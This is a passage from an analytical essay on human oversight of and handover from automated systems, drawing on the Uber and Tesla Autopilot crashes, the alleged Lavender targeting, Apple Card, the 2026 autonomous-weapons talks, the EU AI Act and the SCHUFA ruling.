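This suggests that an earlier alert might have saved Herzberg, although the margin would have been tiny. The NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact. If the system had sounded an alert when it first changed its classification, 5.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez had again needed three seconds, she would have taken over with 2.2 seconds left and would have had to brake fully at once. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the system recognised the emergency, would have come too late even without the delay.

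An early handover would therefore have had to be triggered by uncertainty in the system's assessment, because by the time the system had clearly identified the danger, it was too late to hand over. This would produce many needless alerts, because such software's assessments of objects on a city street are often uncertain.

More automation might have helped Herzberg more than any handover. The Volvo came with emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that the braking would have prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Stopping for a person in the road needs no moral deliberation, and a machine can do it faster than a person can take over.

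### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of adequate protection against the inattention that reliable automation encourages as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews they did carry out in the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, so Uber had reason to know that Vasquez's behaviour was not unique.

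The criminal case concerned only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another Arizona county. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case for further review. She also asked for an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because she thought the video of the collision was probably misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found it considerably brighter than it looked in the video.

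Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers replied that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. They also said she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the television show played on another. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this.

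Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Uber declined to comment on the prosecutor's letter. Company officials did tell investigators that Volvo's braking was incompatible with Uber's own system at the time, and acknowledged that they had underestimated how hard the safety drivers' task would be, according to Streetsblog USA. The systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems. It had also restored the second crew member and installed cameras that sent an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds.

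Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had some power to prevent the death. If she was watching television, she chose the distraction, and it is fair to hold her responsible for that. But Uber controlled the alert, the braking, the crew size and the supervision, and could have changed all of them before the crash. The NTSB could describe those decisions in detail but could not hold anyone accountable for them, because its reports do not assign fault and American law bars their use in lawsuits for damages.

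### Autopilot's last second

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of nearly three seconds just to touch the controls, so this was far too late for a useful handover. This timing does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame.

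As in Tempe, the drivers could have acted without being asked. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven cars that had recorded more detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all had their hands on the wheel. In nine of the cars, the system gave no reminder to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and in four of those it gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use.

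These drivers had apparently satisfied the car's test of engagement, which measured whether they were holding the wheel, not whether they were paying attention to the road. NHTSA noted that misuse such as driver inattention can still point to a defect in the vehicle if the design makes that misuse foreseeable.

A larger review reached similar conclusions. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard:

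| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Drivers could therefore have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 cases, or just over half. But the car could not necessarily have warned them that early. If Autopilot did not detect the parked fire engine, it had no trigger for a handover. A system can hand over early only if it can detect when a situation is beyond its abilities, and in many of these crashes the failure to do so was the original fault.

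Another 111 crashes involved a different kind of failed handover. The driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising that they now had sole responsibility for steering, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. A handover started by the person therefore needs the same clear acceptance as one started by the machine.

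Autopilot's design may also have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The wheel resisted when they tried to adjust the steering, and the automatic steering switched off if they persisted. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with unusually permissive automation. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the recall, as reported in IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*.

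These numbers don't give the rate at which supervision fails. Investigators began with crashes, so they did not count the drivers who noticed a parked fire engine and braked. They also set aside 377 of the 956 cases because the cause was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not properly involved. They never learned of some other crashes, because Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. Even the successful handover in Tempe became public only because the same car killed someone 19 minutes later. Such records are good evidence of how control can fail, but nobody can use them to calculate how often an early, full handover would have prevented harm.

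### The Florida verdict

A Florida jury has since divided responsibility for one Autopilot crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

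In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving most of the responsibility with McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla was ordered to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Most of the total of about $243 million is punitive, so it does not represent a third of the compensation for the harm.

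Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers, as Carscoops reported. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the appeal court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

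The victims' side replied in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still before the court in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

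If the verdict survives, it will show that a court can hold a manufacturer to account without excusing an inattentive driver. People in the blame experiments, by contrast, tended to be lenient towards the machine and its maker when the driver had also made a mistake. The comparison with Tempe is limited because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove a crime. One verdict is also weak evidence of what other juries would do.

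### Approving targets in Gaza

A person can also lack control when there is no emergency and the machine waits for approval. The best-known allegations of this kind concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

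The officers said that, early in the war, they could treat Lavender's output almost as an order, without having to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that his approval added nothing. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. According to the officers, the military had checked a sample by hand and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

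At that speed, an officer could approve 60 names in 20 minutes. If one in ten was wrong, about six people would not belong on the list, and checking their sex would reveal a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman. The officer would have formal authority over all 60 decisions but almost no ability to correct the six errors. On Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who approved every man on the list would have almost no causal responsibility for the result.

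The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not carry out. Six anonymous witnesses are too few to establish how common the practice was, and a statement of the rules does not show that people followed them. Logs of how long each reviewer spent, which intelligence they opened and how often they rejected a name would be much better evidence than either.

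If the officers' account is accurate, the most important moral decision came before any of them saw a name. Somebody decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable and that reviewers need not look for the errors. That was a form of prior control, and whoever made the decision should answer for it. The 20-second approvals obscure that responsibility because they attach a junior officer's name to each target. Full handover would have required giving the officer the evidence and enough time to reach their own conclusion. With thousands of names, the military could have done that only by approving far fewer targets or assigning many more people to review them.

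### The Apple Card inquiry

Accountability can also fail when nobody is in physical danger and the decisions are lawful, as with the Apple Card. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and rejected the charge of unlawful discrimination against women (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms. But a lender may legitimately offer partners different terms if, for example, one holds the credit accounts and the other is only an authorised user.

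Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, could tell the regulator which factors, such as income, debt and missed payments, lay behind the decisions that customers had complained about. Apple's staff could not give customers these explanations, which was part of the lack of transparency that the regulator criticised. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this was a gap in moral accountability without a gap in culpability, since customers were owed reasons even though nobody had broken discrimination law.

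Passing every credit application to a person in advance would have been expensive, and an employee who merely approved the algorithm's figure would have added little. Credit limits are also easy to change afterwards. Customers with a complaint needed someone who could see the reasons for the decision and had the authority to correct it. For a decision like this, a handover after the event can be enough, as long as the person who receives it has more power than Apple's representatives had.

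## Laws and treaty talks: how much control the rules require

Rules on autonomous systems can require a person to make the decision, to be able to intervene, or to set limits before the machine starts. Only the first would amount to full handover to a person. In weapons talks, diplomats have argued over these options for more than a decade, and the European Union has written versions of them into law for civilian systems.

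### The 2026 elements on weapons

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the group agreed on these elements during the night of 4 September 2026.

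The elements define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Shortly before the group adopted them, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the definition treats targets, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. If the people planning an attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, the choice counts as theirs. If they specify only a category and the weapon chooses which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. On this reading, the definition probably excludes a torpedo aimed at a ship that officers have identified, and it includes a mine that attacks any ship with a certain sound. The definition determines which weapons the elements cover but does not ban them.

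The wording on human control changed several times, but none of the three versions quoted here contains the word "meaningful". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the phrase was "human judgement and control", and in September the group changed it to "control and human judgement".

The new word order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement. Israel had objected that the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human, but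 Britain supported the change because human mechanisms are only some of the controls armed forces use. Greece accepted the new order because the draft still made clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the change makes little legal difference. It still makes it easier for a government to count a timer or a geographical boundary as control in itself, when it is only a means by which somebody exercised control earlier.

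Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, which would have required the power to intervene. Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for air defence, but it does not justify making a weapon that circles for an hour impossible to recall. Differentiated approaches to control would allow a rule that requires the power to intervene wherever there is time to use it.

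On the final evening, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it fits a possibility the chair raised in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

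The draft the group debated also listed practical measures, such as limits on target types and on where and how long a weapon operates. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because different circumstances call for different forms of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered all the measures necessary and pointed out that they were already lenient. They set no maximum area or duration, and some required only that a user be able to impose a limit.

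After the session, in den Bosch summarised the agreed text as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. This mainly requires control in advance. Commanders must be able to judge what a weapon is likely to do and keep its effects within the law, but they do not have to decide on each target. Article 36 went further in 2013, when it demanded control over individual attacks.

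### The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

In the ICRC's view, the existing laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and so to be able to anticipate and limit them. The ICRC does not think these laws necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but said any treaty would need further rules.

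One of these is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military target while it carries soldiers, but may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a military target. An earlier draft contained this limit on targets, but the group removed it.

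The proposed ban does not mention handover, but it would leave humans to make every decision to target a person. No rule the group agreed on goes that far. But the ban would not guarantee that the human really decided. A system that only recommends names for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name, as Israeli officers alleged happened with Lavender. The ban would need an accompanying rule on how much a person must know and consider before approving an attack.

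Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It warned that the talks had come to focus so much on compliance with existing law that states might neglect the wider importance of meaningful human control. A weapon could comply with the laws of war even if nobody could explain why it killed a particular person.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This is slightly too strong. A commander who knowingly releases a weapon she cannot control can still answer for releasing it. But she cannot explain the choice of target, because neither she nor anyone else made it. The coalition's argument works better as a claim about accountability for individual attacks.

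### The Review Conference of November 2026

The elements then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had called for a mandate to complete a treaty within one year (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

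The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. The conference agreed on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited the conference's president.

Reuters counted about 100 states that supported binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reported. Under the consensus rule, a few objections can block agreement despite that much support.

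The three states' objections overlap, but the public record covers some in more detail than others. Russia set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It also called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of control. The United States has likewise argued that existing law is sufficient. Israel's comments on the draft mainly concerned wording that might imply continuous supervision or bring in obligations from outside the laws of war.

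The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and a new treaty would repeat some of them. But those laws do not specify how much a commander must understand about a weapon that selects its own targets, or how long it may operate unsupervised. If each state answers such questions for itself, it will be hard to prove that a commander had too little control. Austria made a similar point at the preparatory meeting when it warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

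Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had said in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. The new mandate calls for an instrument and not just further discussion, but the states that objected to a treaty in 2026 can object again in 2028. Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. A treaty made there might attract many states but not the major military powers.

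### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

While the talks continue, the most important rules for American weapons are domestic. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

The word "appropriate" allows widely different levels of human judgement. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They must pass realistic tests, and most need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. The people who authorise or operate them must follow the laws of war. An officer can therefore exercise the required judgement when she decides to launch a weapon, even if she does not know exactly what it will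 hit.

One provision nevertheless resembles a pre-emptive handover. A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Under a rule like this, the fictional military ambulance whose message failed to get through could not have taken a longer detour than its commander had allowed.

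However, the trigger is a conflict with the commander's limits, not the moral sensitivity of the situation. Suppose a commander permits attacks on military trucks in a certain valley for one hour, and one full of prisoners enters after 20 minutes. If the weapon recognises only the truck, nothing prompts it to contact anyone. The directive is also an internal order, so the department can change it without asking other states.

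### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
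- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify any that the deployer has to carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital, for example, could not meet this duty by assigning oversight to a junior nurse who had no power to overrule the software. This requirement resembles the design principle that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability.

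Emergency triage of patients is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with hiring, personal credit scoring and setting priorities for sending out firefighters. In the autonomous design from the triage experiments, the professional could only watch, so Article 14 would bar a real hospital from using it in that form. If the designers added an override and a stop button, the same system might comply even though the program still made every decision. Article 14 therefore requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not usually require a person to decide.

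Article 14's requirement on over-reliance is also fairly weak. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but someone who knows about it may still defer to a confident recommendation. A deployer could do more by showing the recommendation only after the overseer has recorded their own judgement, but the article does not require this.

Stopping the machine may also be the wrong remedy. A factory robot is usually safest when it stands still, but a rescue robot that stops beside a victim leaves them in the fire. Its designers would have to decide what counts as safe for everyone involved. The Act's list does not clearly cover a robot already working inside a burning building, although other parts of the Act might apply.

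Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule has exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Because the two people are checking the machine's answer, this is a demanding form of approval rather than a full handover.

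None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, now begin on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, anyone affected by a significant automated decision has to rely mainly on older law.

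### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The most relevant older law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

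An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the machine has decided. That may be good enough for a credit limit, but it would not help someone a robot had already decided not to rescue.

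Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to get around the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends this score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that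 its customers made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that had referred the case said a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, or from the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated. Apple's representatives were similarly unable to explain credit limits to customers who asked.

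This judgment matters for partial human control because, like Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility, it depends on more than who formally has the final say. But the court set no numerical limit, so it remains unclear how often a lender may follow the score. A percentage would not settle the matter either, because a careful employee may simply agree with an accurate score.

SCHUFA's score also shows that a machine can in effect make a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a brigade's officers always keep the crew out if the robot puts the chance of collapse above 20 per cent. The robot's estimate then determines the decision, as SCHUFA's score did, even though a robot that reports only facts and probabilities appears to leave the choice to the officer. A full handover therefore depends on how the officer uses the information as well as on what the message contains.

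Article 22 would probably not apply to that robot, because it covers decisions based on personal data and the robot's estimate concerns a building. The SCHUFA judgment is still a useful example of how lawmakers could deal with nominal human control, but it probably does not bind the fire brigade in this case.

### How close the rules come to full handover

| Rule | Must a person make the decision? | Must a person be able to intervene? | What people must do beforehand |
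|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 weapons elements (not binding) | No, not for each target | Not constantly, on Türkiye's reading | Judge the likely effects and limit them |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, if they have activated the weapon | Only in some situations | Test the weapon and set limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk duties postponed) | Usually no; two people must confirm a biometric match | Yes | Design the system for oversight and assign trained overseers |
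| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Establish that an exception applies before automating the decision |

Article 22, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case, comes closest to requiring a person to make the whole decision. It generally prohibits leaving significant decisions to a machine, and having a person sign off on the machine's decision is not enough to comply. But it allows the machine to advise if the person does not rely too heavily on the advice, and its exceptions can allow a person to become involved only after the machine has decided.

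The US directive comes closer to early handover, because a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or consult an operator before continuing. But it requires only "additional" input from the operator, who may simply approve a recommendation. A rule for full, early handover would have to combine the directive's timing with the SCHUFA judgment's focus on who really decides. It would also have to give the person a minimum time to understand the case and reach a decision, which none of the four rules requires.
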